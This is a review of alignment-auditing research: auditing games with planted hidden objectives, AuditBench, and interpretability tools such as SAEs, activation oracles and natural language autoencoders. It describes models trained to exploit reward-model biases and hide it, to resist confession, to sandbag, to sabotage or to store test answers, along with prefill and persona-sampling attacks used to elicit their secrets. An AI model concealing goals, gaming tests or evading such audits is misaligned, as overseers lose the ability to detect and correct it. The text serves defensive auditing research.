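Marks and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game, published in 2025 as *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They based the planted flaw on a real weakness in how developers train chatbots. A reward model scores the chatbot's answers, and training pushes the chatbot towards high-scoring answers. If the reward model makes systematic errors, the chatbot can learn to exploit them. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues note in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025) that this is a known problem in frontier models and contributes to sycophancy.

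Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how the model, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, acquired its flaw:

1. *Knowledge.* The model trained on a collection of text that included synthetic documents about an invented academic paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford. The paper lists 52 biases that all reward models are said to share. Some are harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and others are dangerous, such as a dislike of answers that tell users to see a doctor.
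2. *Behaviour.* Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

The researchers deliberately left out five of the 52 biases. A model that had only learned 47 habits would have no reason to act on the other five, but one that had learned to do whatever reward models score highly should act on all 52. In their replication with Llama 3.3 70B, Sheshadri and colleagues found that training on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers also made the model exploit the held-out biases more often. Training only on high-scoring answers generalised less well.

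One of the biases also gives the model a reason to hide that it aims for high scores. Reward models supposedly give extremely low scores to answers admitting that flaws in training might affect a model's behaviour.

To win the game, an investigator had to find the cause of the strange behaviours. Chocolate in an unlikely recipe is only a symptom.

### What the blind teams found

Three of the four teams discovered the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later project that turns the game into a benchmark. When Smith and colleagues cut back their SAE research, they were still particularly excited about using SAEs for exploratory debugging, and gave the game as an example.

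The interpretability audit used an SAE trained partly on the synthetic documents and examined the latents active at the token where the model's reply begins. Anthropic researchers have often found latents related to reward models active at that token. This helps an auditor connect an odd habit to a cause before the model has written any of its answer.

The model also revealed its secret in text, though rarely. Marks and colleagues suspected that it had learned secrecy only in its role as the assistant, so they had it write in other roles. In *user persona sampling*, the model writes the user's next message. In *third-person sampling*, it continues a text about an assistant that behaves strangely. These methods revealed information about reward-model biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples respectively. Such low rates can be enough because sampling takes little compute. If samples are independent,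 100 user persona samples have a 70% chance of including at least one that reveals such information, and 20 third-person samples have a 91% chance. However, when Sheshadri and colleagues trained their replica to keep its secret under questioning, the rates for both methods fell almost to zero.

### Searching the training data

An auditor who has the training data can also search it for the cause of the hidden behaviour. In *semantic search*, an embedding model compares the auditor's query with every document and returns those closest in meaning, even if they use different words. Marks found this method to be a strong baseline in the auditing game.

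The search still needs a good query. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the same model to an auditing agent, a language model that investigates by itself. The agent did better when it could search only the pretraining data than when it could search everything. With only the pretraining data, it often searched for something like "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. With all the data, it seemed to treat the later stages of training as the source of the problem and spent most of its time searching there.

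Many auditors also can't use this baseline. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) note in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* that external auditors can generally only send prompts to an unreleased model and read its answers. Semantic search suits this flaw unusually well because a set of documents describes its cause. If a model learned to exploit its grader by trial and error, there might be no such document.

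### Agents in place of human teams

Human teams can't replay an auditing game once they know the answer. They also vary in skill, and there are too few experts to get reliable statistics. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes AI agents that play instead. Researchers can run an agent many times from the same starting point, with and without a tool, and measure how much the tool helps.

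The investigator agent could chat with the model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, it used interpretability to form the hypothesis that the model recommends bottled water too often, then confirmed this in conversation. A single agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time under realistic conditions, and often failed because it stuck to an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability and semantic search were the most important tools. The researchers had used this game to develop the agent, so its success rate may be lower on a new game.

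Another of Anthropic's agents holds hundreds of conversations in parallel and looks for anything worrying. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours without using interpretability, but it produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to review.

### What the SAE had seen

The agents' success depended on the data used to train the SAE. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents auditing the same model could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the synthetic documents, but failed with an SAE trained on data without those documents.

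This suggests that the SAE served partly as a search tool. If the synthetic documents are among the texts that most strongly activate a latent, an auditor interpreting that latent is reading the training data that reveals the hidden behaviour, much as if they had searched for "reward model". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the concern that SAEs may essentially be a complicated interface for semantic search.

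With the SAE, an auditor can single out one of the many subjects in a training corpus without a search query, because a latent for that subject is active whenever the model starts a reply. The latent also links the documents on that subject to the model's present behaviour, whereas an ordinary search can show only that the documents exist.

The failure without the documents also fits Charbel-Raphaël's prediction about SAEs and sleeper agents. A developer could train the SAE on all of the model's training data, at considerable cost, but a concept the model had pieced together from hints in many documents might still be too rare to get a latent.

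Later tests with SAEs trained on generic data gave mixed results. In their replication, Sheshadri and colleagues used a ready-made SAE for the original Llama model. They added up each latent's activity at the start of the replies and examined the 20 latents with the highest totals. One was active when the model gave a country's population in brackets, used needless decimal places, recommended films or urged people to vote, all of which are on the list of biases. It was also active on the synthetic documents, including mentions of the Oxford study. The model therefore seems to have linked these different habits to a common cause, and the SAE detected this link without being trained on the documents.

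An auditor might not have noticed the latent. In the original Llama, the same latent responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms, so its description would not suggest a hidden motive. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, and they took their prompts from the dataset that had taught the model to exploit the biases. They did not run an auditing game, and they say they are unsure whether the latent would have helped a team.

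Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents an SAE trained only on generic data, but it did not reliably improve their success rate, whether or not they could search the training data. The agents found latents for individual habits, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias, which underlies those habits. Natural language autoencoders, covered in the next section, did help on this model.

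### Models that keep a secret

The reward-bias game tests only one flaw. Cywiński and colleagues created three more kinds of model, each of which uses a piece of knowledge but denies having it.

| Model | Secret | Auditor's task |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo (Gemma 2 9B) | A word, such as "gold", about which the model gives hints | Name the word in one guess |
| Side constraint (Llama 3.3 70B) | An instruction in the prompt, such as "reply in Polish", written in Base64 code | Describe the instruction in five guesses |
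| User gender (Gemma 2 9B) | Whether the user is male or female | Choose between the two |

The auditor was a smaller language model that received the output of one tool and used it to guess the secret. It was told what kind of secret each model had, so these experiments test how well a tool extracts a secret, which is easier than discovering that one exists.

*Black-box* tools use only text. In a *prefill attack*, the auditor writes the opening of the model's reply, for example "My secret is:", and the model continues from there. *White-box* tools use activations. The *logit lens* converts an activation from a middle layer into the words that the model would be most likely to write next if it had no further layers. For the SAE, the researchers had to choose which latents to show the auditor, and they ranked each latent f by

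score(f) = ā_f · log(1/d_f),

where ā_f is its average activity on selected tokens of the prompt and d_f is the share of tokens in general text on which it is active. A latent with an average of 5 that is active on one token in ten scores 5 × 2.3 = 11.5. One with an average of only 2 that is active on one token in 10,000 scores 2 × 9.2 = 18.4 and ranks higher. The formula favours latents that are unusual for the prompt, without using any labels for the secret.

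When the auditor asked about the secret directly, prefill attacks and user persona sampling succeeded over 90% of the time on the side-constraint and gender models. White-box tools also beat the baseline of reading the model's answer, but by a smaller margin. On the Taboo model, almost no method worked, because fine-tuning had strongly suppressed the English word. Prefill attacks did notably better at eliciting the word in another language.

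White-box tools were more useful when the models answered ordinary questions. The logit lens and the SAE both raised the auditor's success rate in most settings, while the same information from the models before fine-tuning mostly did not help. Cywiński and colleagues explain the difference by noting that a model can refuse a direct question without representing the secret. Auditors should therefore record activations while the model is doing something that requires the hidden knowledge. Words from the logit lens helped more than descriptions of SAE latents, but each secret was simple enough to express in a few words, which favours the logit lens.

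### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare tools on a wider range of flaws. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, invented citations on AI safety, and praise reserved for Anthropic's researchers. They made four models for each behaviour, 56 in total. Two of the four learned from conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and two from documents that describe it. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

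Before this last step, the models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations on about 9%. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the stronger method reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards. It could always chat with the target model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It submitted up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The researchers ran the auditor 16 times on each model with each tool.

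| Tool, in addition to chat | Uses activations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion, with generated prompts | No | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling, with generated prompts | No | 53.2% |
| Prefill attacks, with generated prompts | No | 51.6% |
| None | No | 35.5% |
| The same three tools, with the agent's own prompts | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | No | 30.9% |
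| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target model continues raw text outside any conversation. The tool gave the best results when another language model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at once. When the agent had to write its own prompts, it did not use the tool at all in two thirds of runs.

The best black-box tools seem to work partly by making a model reproduce its training data. Text completion was most successful on the models trained on documents, with success rates of 82.6% to 86.6%. User persona sampling exposed the model that flatters Anthropic's researchers because the invented users kept claiming to work at Anthropic. The agent then tried such claims itself and saw the effect. These tools are therefore a way to search the training data without access to it. Like searching the data directly, they should help less with a flaw that no text in the training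 data describes or demonstrates.

White-box tools were useful mainly on the easiest models, which had learned their hidden behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On these models, the agent's success rate averaged 46.9% with the five white-box tools, compared with 40.2% with chat alone. On models with the stronger training against confession, white-box tools lowered the agent's success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. On the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool, white-box or not, improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

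SAEs provided little benefit on any type of model. Their best result was on a model that opposes AI regulation. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE, because it used active latents for AI governance and criticism of government to choose its questions. On the same model, activation oracles reached 14 of 16, and two of the black-box tools reached 15. The SAE was trained on the original Llama, so it may have lacked latents for what fine-tuning added.

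The most successful white-box tools were activation oracles and a steering vector, and both depend on supervision. To get the vector, the researchers took activations for replies whose opening invites a confession and subtracted activations for replies with a harmless opening. They didn't need to know what the model would confess to. This qualifies the argument that supervised search can find only what somebody has named, because a direction for a general concept such as "confessing" can help to reveal a specific behaviour that nobody has named.

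The same idea can mislead. Steering models towards honesty often produced false confessions of misalignment, and the agent wasted time on false leads.

### From evidence to a hypothesis

A tool can return the right evidence without the agent drawing the right conclusion. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap*. One of their models writes code that passes the given tests by storing the expected answers instead of solving the problem. The SAE returned a latent for the input and output formats of programming competitions, which was a good clue. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code but didn't check for stored answers. A judge who knows the behaviour would recognise the clue, so testing only whether the evidence is present overstates how useful the tool is.

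The gap also appears with other tools. Summaries of Petri's conversations with another model directly described the model growing more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the agent misread this as sycophancy. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents may narrow the gap. The low scores for SAEs on AuditBench therefore reflect weaknesses in both the dictionary and the agent using it.

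### How planted flaws differ from natural ones

Planted flaws may be unusually easy to find because the training that creates them is so narrow. For an earlier draft of their paper, Cywiński and colleagues fine-tuned the Taboo model only on examples related to its secret, which biased its activations so strongly that white-box tools were unrealistically effective. When they added ten times as much unrelated chat data, those tools largely stopped working on direct questions. Research comparing models before and after training, covered in a later section, finds similar traces in other narrowly trained models. A flaw that emerged gradually over a long training process might be spread more thinly through the model.

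In other respects, planted flaws may be harder to find, because the organisers train their models to resist interrogation, while a model with a natural flaw might not hide it. AuditBench's results vary so much with the training method that its average success rates can't be used to predict how an audit of a real model would go. How well auditing through conversation works also depends on the flaw. In a game by Taylor and colleagues (2025), some models deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities, and auditors with only black-box access could not identify these models.

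Auditors in these games also know that the model has a hidden behaviour, so they can keep looking until they find it, and wrong guesses usually carry no penalty. An agent in AuditBench gets ten guesses per run, so it could include flattery among them in every run and always succeed on the models that flatter. In a real audit, someone has to decide when to stop looking, and a false alarm could delay a release or discredit the method.

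In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent examined five models, three trained to sabotage Anthropic and two benign, and classified all five correctly. Guessing by coin toss would achieve this once in 32 attempts on average. However, the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, so the result does not measure how often auditors would clear a model that hides its flaw.

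## Translating activations into words, with and without labels

Auditors who use an SAE rely on a language model's description of each latent, and in the auditing games these descriptions often failed to point to the cause of a behaviour. Several newer methods translate the activation itself into words. Some learn to do this from labelled examples and others without them, so the choice between supervised and unsupervised search comes up again.

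### Lenses

The simplest of these methods return single words. The logit lens, which did well on some of the secret-keeping models, multiplies a middle-layer activation by W_U, the matrix the model uses at its last layer to score every token in its vocabulary. The results are often unreadable in early layers, where a concept may have a different direction than in the last layer.

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces the *Jacobian lens*, which corrects for this difference. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activation h at token t would change the final-layer activations at that token and at later ones (t′ ≥ t). They averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

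J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ, rescaling the result, and then multiplying by W_U gives a ranked list of words. In an average context, the activation would make the model more likely to write these words, now or later. If J_ℓ were the identity matrix, the method would be the logit lens.

Neither lens needs labels. On the reward-bias model from the previous section, the Jacobian lens returned "reward" and "bias", a good hint about the root cause. But it covers only concepts with their own token, and a list of words doesn't show how they are related. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, predicts that the lens will be useful, for example for generating hypotheses about unusual behaviour, but limited.

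The Jacobian lens may also suit some models better than others. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, it did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, though both models are tiny by current standards. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts activations into groups, calculates a separate matrix for each group, and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings.

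### Training a model to answer questions about activations

Researchers can train a language model to take an activation as input and answer questions about it in whole sentences. Correct answers to train on are hard to find, because nobody can look at an activation and write down what it represents. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) avoid this problem by deciding in advance what the activation should contain.

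The researchers put an instruction such as "Imagine you are a pirate" before an ordinary question such as "What color is the sky?" and record the activations. OpenAI's o1-preview then writes questions and answers about the result, such as "How will the assistant speak?" and "Like a pirate". A copy of the original model, called the decoder, learns to answer these questions from the activations. To stop the decoder from copying the instruction, the researchers often withhold the activations for the instruction's tokens and supply only those for later tokens, which still contain some information about it. The dataset has 16,732 examples: 4,670 about goals, 3,359 about personas and 8,703 about information in the prompt.

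The decoder could identify personas that were not in its training data. In one test, a hidden prompt told a model to pretend to be one of 25 scientists absent from that data. The decoder identified the scientist 18.7 percentage points more often than GPT-4 did, even though GPT-4 read the whole conversation and the decoder had only the activations for the user's messages.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on a wider range of tasks, about a million examples in all, and called them activation oracles. They used three kinds of data:

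- the questions and answers from LatentQA;
- seven existing classification datasets, rewritten as yes-or-no questions such as "Is this statement true?";
- *context prediction*, in which the oracle receives up to 20 activations and has to write up to 20 of the tokens that came before or after them.

Context prediction needs no labels because the text itself provides the answer. In an experiment with 400,000 examples, replacing 60% of the labelled data with context prediction improved most scores. Activation oracles therefore learn to answer questions through supervision, but much of their skill at reading activations comes from unlabelled text.

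The oracles also worked on fine-tuned models, although they had been trained only on activations from the original ones. On the secret-keeping models of Cywiński and colleagues, an oracle identified the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. On the models with a hidden instruction, the oracle scored 59% and the best such method 52%. Another test used models that had learned invented facts about fictional people. Given activations from a prompt containing only a person's name, the oracles for open models got about 14% of the facts right, compared with 5% for an untrained copy of the model.

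### How the labels narrow an oracle

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that researchers can train a question-answering model only on activations whose content they know. For example, they know that a model is playing a pirate because they told it to. They have no comparable activations from models that privately suspect a test or pursue a hidden goal, so the question-answering model has to generalise to those cases from instructed role-play like the pirate. The same gap exists between instructed lies and strategic deception, and the conference abstract of *LatentQA* accordingly calls the data "pseudo-labeled".

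*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) found that many LatentQA questions are about details of the prompt that the activations may not contain, so an oracle can do well in training only by guessing. An oracle can also succeed through *text inversion*, which means reconstructing the nearby text from the activations and answering from that, as any reader could.

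Bauer and colleagues tried to write questions that avoid both problems. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a passage of the target model's written reasoning in two. Claude then wrote a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first part but might be answerable from its activations. Replacing LatentQA with these questions raised the oracle's score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. With three further changes, including using activations from several layers, the score reached 0.435.

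Other recent training data also relies less on written labels. The oracle in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) spent 25% of its training predicting the target model's own answers and reasoning steps, 37.5% on context prediction, and 37.5% on the model's representation of its user. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines how further fine-tuning can leave an oracle with blind spots for particular concepts.

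### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) follows the same plan as an SAE, but its intermediate code is a few paragraphs of text instead of a sparse list of numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published the method in May 2026, and Slava Chalnev independently arrived at a similar one. It uses two language models, which both start as copies of the target model. The *verbaliser* (AV) receives one activation h and writes an explanation z. The *reconstructor* (AR), which has only the layers up to the one that h came from, receives z and tries to work out h. Training minimises

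E‖h − AR(z)‖²,

the average squared error over many activations and the explanations written for them. The researchers scale every activation to length 1, so if the reconstruction also has length 1, the error is 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two.

Each training step goes as follows:

1. The target model processes some text, and the researchers take an activation from a middle or late layer.
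2. The verbaliser writes several explanations of it.
3. The reconstructor turns each explanation back into an activation.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to write explanations like those with the smallest errors, while ordinary regression improves the reconstructor.

Suppose the reconstruction from one explanation has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the original, and the reconstruction from another has 0.6. Their errors are 0.4 and 0.8, so the verbaliser learns to write explanations more like the first, without anyone telling it which concepts to mention.

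This objective doesn't require the explanations to be readable, and some early runs produced garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a *warm start*. They cut off texts at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise each one. They then train the verbaliser to produce the summary from the last activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. During reinforcement learning, they penalise the verbaliser for moving too far from this starting point.

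They measure progress by the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − E‖h − AR(z)‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0 and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The warm start reached 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The verbaliser and reconstructor could have learned to encode information in the explanations that a human reader would not see. To check, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

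### The influence of the warm start

The warm start is a form of human guidance, though it uses no concept labels. Claude writes the summaries under instructions to focus on what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" when the text breaks off. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that these instructions are leading and introduce unknown biases.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests this by changing the warm-start summaries for an NLA on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. In one version, every summary ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The sentence disappeared from the NLA's explanations within the first 12% of reinforcement learning, presumably because it used up space without helping the reconstructor. Irrelevant opinions in the warm start may therefore do little lasting harm.

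An NLA warm-started on deliberately false summaries written by Claude reached a final FVE of 0.68, almost the same as the normal version's 0.70, although a judge found 99.3% of its claims implausible. Even in the normal version, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of training. The false version may have scored nearly as well because explanations usually end with a paragraph about the last token, which even the false summaries tended to quote correctly. An NLA trained on that paragraph alone reached an FVE of 0.67, so errors in the rest of an explanation apparently lower FVE very little.

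There is also a mathematical reason why a true statement may earn no reward. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, show that if an explanation leaves several activations possible, the lowest achievable error is

2 − 2‖μ‖,

where μ is the average of the possible activations. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The average is zero and the error is 2. An explanation that correctly rules out up and down leaves right and left, whose average is also zero, so the error is still 2. Lek and colleagues propose a different training signal, in which the reconstructor uses the explanation to remove noise from a blurred copy of the activation. On three models, this kept most of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth in unsupported claims.

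The FVE is therefore a poor measure of whether an explanation is true. It may not even measure how well the reconstruction preserves the model's behaviour, since *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) found that reconstructing activations better does not necessarily reconstruct behaviour better.

### Auditing without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on the reward-bias model, which had learned to exploit supposed flaws in reward models and to hide that it was doing so. They trained the NLA and an SAE on generic text that did not include the synthetic documents about the flaws. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model with different sets of tools. The agent succeeded if its report showed that the model knew of these flaws as a documented phenomenon.

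| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding the NLA | Effect of adding the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Success rose from under 3% to 12–15% | No reliable gain |
| Pretraining text only | No gain, since search was enough | No reliable gain |
| All training data | Success rose | No reliable gain |

The percentages come from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). In a typical successful run without training data, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and applied the NLA to the reply. The explanations described the chocolate as an example of known reward-model biases, most often at the token where the reply begins.

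A success rate of 12% to 15% is low, but an auditor without the training data had hardly any other way to find the cause. When the agent could search the pretraining text alone, the NLA was almost a distraction. NLAs mainly helped agents connect quirks they had already noticed to the underlying motive. They did not significantly increase the number of individual quirks agents found.

The comparison with the SAE favours the NLA because the researchers made the verbaliser from a copy of the reward-bias model, so its weights already contained what that model had learned from the synthetic documents. The verbaliser could have recognised "chocolate in a recipe" in the activation and supplied the connection to reward models from its own weights. Lek and colleagues cite evidence that verbalisers sometimes do this. If that happened here, the activation did not contain the motive, though this may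 not matter to an auditor, since the knowledge comes from the suspect model either way.

Comparing layers gives some evidence against this explanation. NLAs trained on a later layer, two thirds of the way through the model, mentioned specific biases but not reward models in general. These NLAs presumably had access to the same memories, so the difference suggests that the earlier activations contained something more. An auditor could also easily miss the motive by choosing the wrong layer.

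An auditor may not need a new NLA for each model. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), NLAs trained on four original models were used to explain activations from twelve Taboo versions of those models, and the explanations contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions. The verbaliser couldn't have learned the secret word in its own training.

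### Behaviour that nobody planted

The same tools did much worse on natural behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected thousands of unexpected behaviours from open models. In one, Gemma 3 27B gave the range of randomNum(10, 2), a call that picks a random number, as 2 to 9, when it is really 2 to 11. The names of the function's inputs caused the error, which occurred in 26 of 30 answers when they were "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

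An agent read the original transcript and a proposed edit, then judged whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. None of these tools improved on reading the transcript alone, for either target model or any of the three agent models. The explanations usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but almost never linked them. A judge found a statement of the form "X causes Y" for only 0.6% of the claims where the edit did change the behaviour.

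When a flaw has been planted in a model, an auditor can look for concepts in the activations that are foreign to the prompt. In the random-number example, the cause was two words in the prompt itself. A hidden motive in a real model might be more like a planted flaw. The test also covers only causes that someone can change by editing the prompt. Still, the random-number result is a bad sign for using these tools on questions that have no such check.

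Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, had Qwen3-8B classify a writer's age group, native language or historical period, either from the text or from an NLA's explanations of a few of Qwen's activations. Qwen was more accurate with the explanations under almost every wording of the question, so its activations contained information about the writers that its answers from the text did not reflect. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so an auditor with a stronger model may not need the NLA for this task.

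In their results, all the scores improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, the NLA became worse at revealing the historical period and the methods Qwen used to solve maths problems, even though reconstruction kept improving.

### Different kinds of error

NLAs and oracles both produce made-up claims, but in different ways. Lek and colleagues measured such claims in four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. One judge answered questions using only the explanations, and another compared each claim in the explanations with the original text.

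| Target model | Correct answers about the text | Correct choice of continuation out of ten | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

The explanations were informative even though most of their claims were unsupported. For a text that gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, the explanation offered three wrong names but correctly conveyed that the text was about someone's real name. When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate in Claude models.

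A claim that the text doesn't support can still be true of the model. If a model is thinking of a secret word, a claim that mentions the word has no support in the text, but it is what an auditor hopes to see. These figures therefore don't measure how often an NLA is wrong about a model's thoughts, which nobody has a way to measure directly.

For the NLA on Claude Opus 4.6, the text supported 64% of claims about themes, but only 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details. A claim was also more likely to be true if it recurred in the explanations of several nearby tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read explanations for themes and repeated points. Deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a single claim was true.

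Checking for repetition takes a lot of compute because the verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so covering a transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging neighbouring activations and explaining the average. This helped reveal made-up facts, which leave a signal across a whole passage, but it hid the Taboo word, which appears mainly at the start of a reply. They also reduced false claims by adding a judge that rewarded accurate statements about the text, though such a judge cannot check claims about the model's thoughts. Using the judge throughout training made the explanations vague, so they used it only in a short final phase.

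Another problem with oracles is that their answers depend on how the question is worded. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned NLA verbalisers into oracles by training them on the LatentQA data, and found that simple changes of wording moved the scores by about ten percentage points. One test compared "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" Training on a single narrow dataset probably made these oracles more sensitive to wording than they needed to be. Oracles that had first learned to reproduce the preceding text were often as good and took fewer resources to train, so the unsupervised NLA training was not essential.

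Wording affects an oracle's accuracy partly by shifting its threshold for answering "yes". Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on Qwen tended to answer "no" to everything. On a test for sycophancy, one had an accuracy of 0.50, which is chance, but an AUC of 0.83 when they compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Free-text answers can also be too generic to check, as about half of an oracle's answers were in a test on safety tasks described in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026).

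Asking an oracle the same question repeatedly also helps. On the Taboo task, Bauer and colleagues took ten answers to each question and kept a result only if at least eight agreed. This left 19.4% of the questions, and 94.3% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 46.6% without the filter. But because all ten answers are to the same question, agreement can't reveal a mistake prompted by that question.

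### The weight of unprompted output

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' main argument for unsupervised explanations is that an oracle can guess its answer from the question. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the NLA's explanations mentioned Russian long before the reply began. An oracle asked whether the model thought the user was Russian could have guessed "yes" because the question made that plausible, whereas the NLA was given no such cue. The researchers also doubt that anyone would have thought to ask.

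Invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain belief. An oracle says "yes" 90% of the time if the belief is there and 40% of the time if it isn't. After a "yes", the probability of the belief is

0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.20.

Suppose an NLA mentions the belief only 50% of the time if it is there, but just 1% of the time if it isn't, because it could have mentioned countless other things. After a mention, the probability is

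0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.85.

The NLA misses the belief more often, but a mention counts for much more.

This advantage shrinks when an auditor reads many explanations and picks out the striking ones. If each explanation independently has a 1% chance of containing a given false claim, 50 explanations have a 39% chance of containing it at least once. The chance of finding a striking false claim is higher still if a dozen others would have struck the auditor equally. Comparing how often similar claims appear can help. In the Russian case, mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the NLA was not just naming languages at random.

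Even without a question, the verbaliser still has cues. Activations carry a lot of information about the text, and explanations sometimes quote it word for word. If a scenario looks artificial, a verbaliser might write "this is a test" because of the scenario, whether or not the target model has drawn that conclusion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this is less likely than with an oracle or a follow-up question to the model, since the verbaliser sees only one activation and has less material for new inferences, but they call this speculation. They showed that NLA explanations mention testing less often when they make a scenario more realistic, and more often when they make it less realistic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) interprets this more cautiously, as evidence that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use.

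The claim that NLAs suggest hypotheses nobody would have thought of is weaker. *Would this change your answer?* examines four published cases in which an NLA helped to explain a Claude model's behaviour, including the Russian replies. In each case, Claude Opus could propose the same cause from a description of the behaviour alone. This removes the best public examples of an NLA finding something a good guesser would have missed. The NLA can still be useful, because an auditor with a list of guesses still has to find the right one.

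If either method's output doesn't mention something, that is weak evidence that the activations don't encode it. An NLA may leave out a belief because mentioning it would not improve the reconstruction, and a language model may be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor trigger that other methods can detect but the model can't describe. An oracle at least lets an auditor ask about a specific concern.

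NLAs also allow a check that oracles don't, because the reconstructor can turn edited text back into an activation. In the couplet where a model plans to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the explanation and edited related words. They reconstructed an activation from each version and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the model ended the line with "mouse" or "house". This result supports the claim that the model was planning a rhyme, but the same explanation included quotes from lines of verse that were never in the prompt.

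## Finding what training changed in a model

Most of the audits described so far examined a single model, so the auditor had to search through everything the model represents, most of which is harmless. An auditor who also has an earlier version can ignore what the two versions share and inspect only what changed. Researchers call this *model diffing*, after the "diff" tools that show programmers which lines of code have changed. In Anthropic's example, a programmer approving an update to a million lines of code reviews only the 50 lines that differ.

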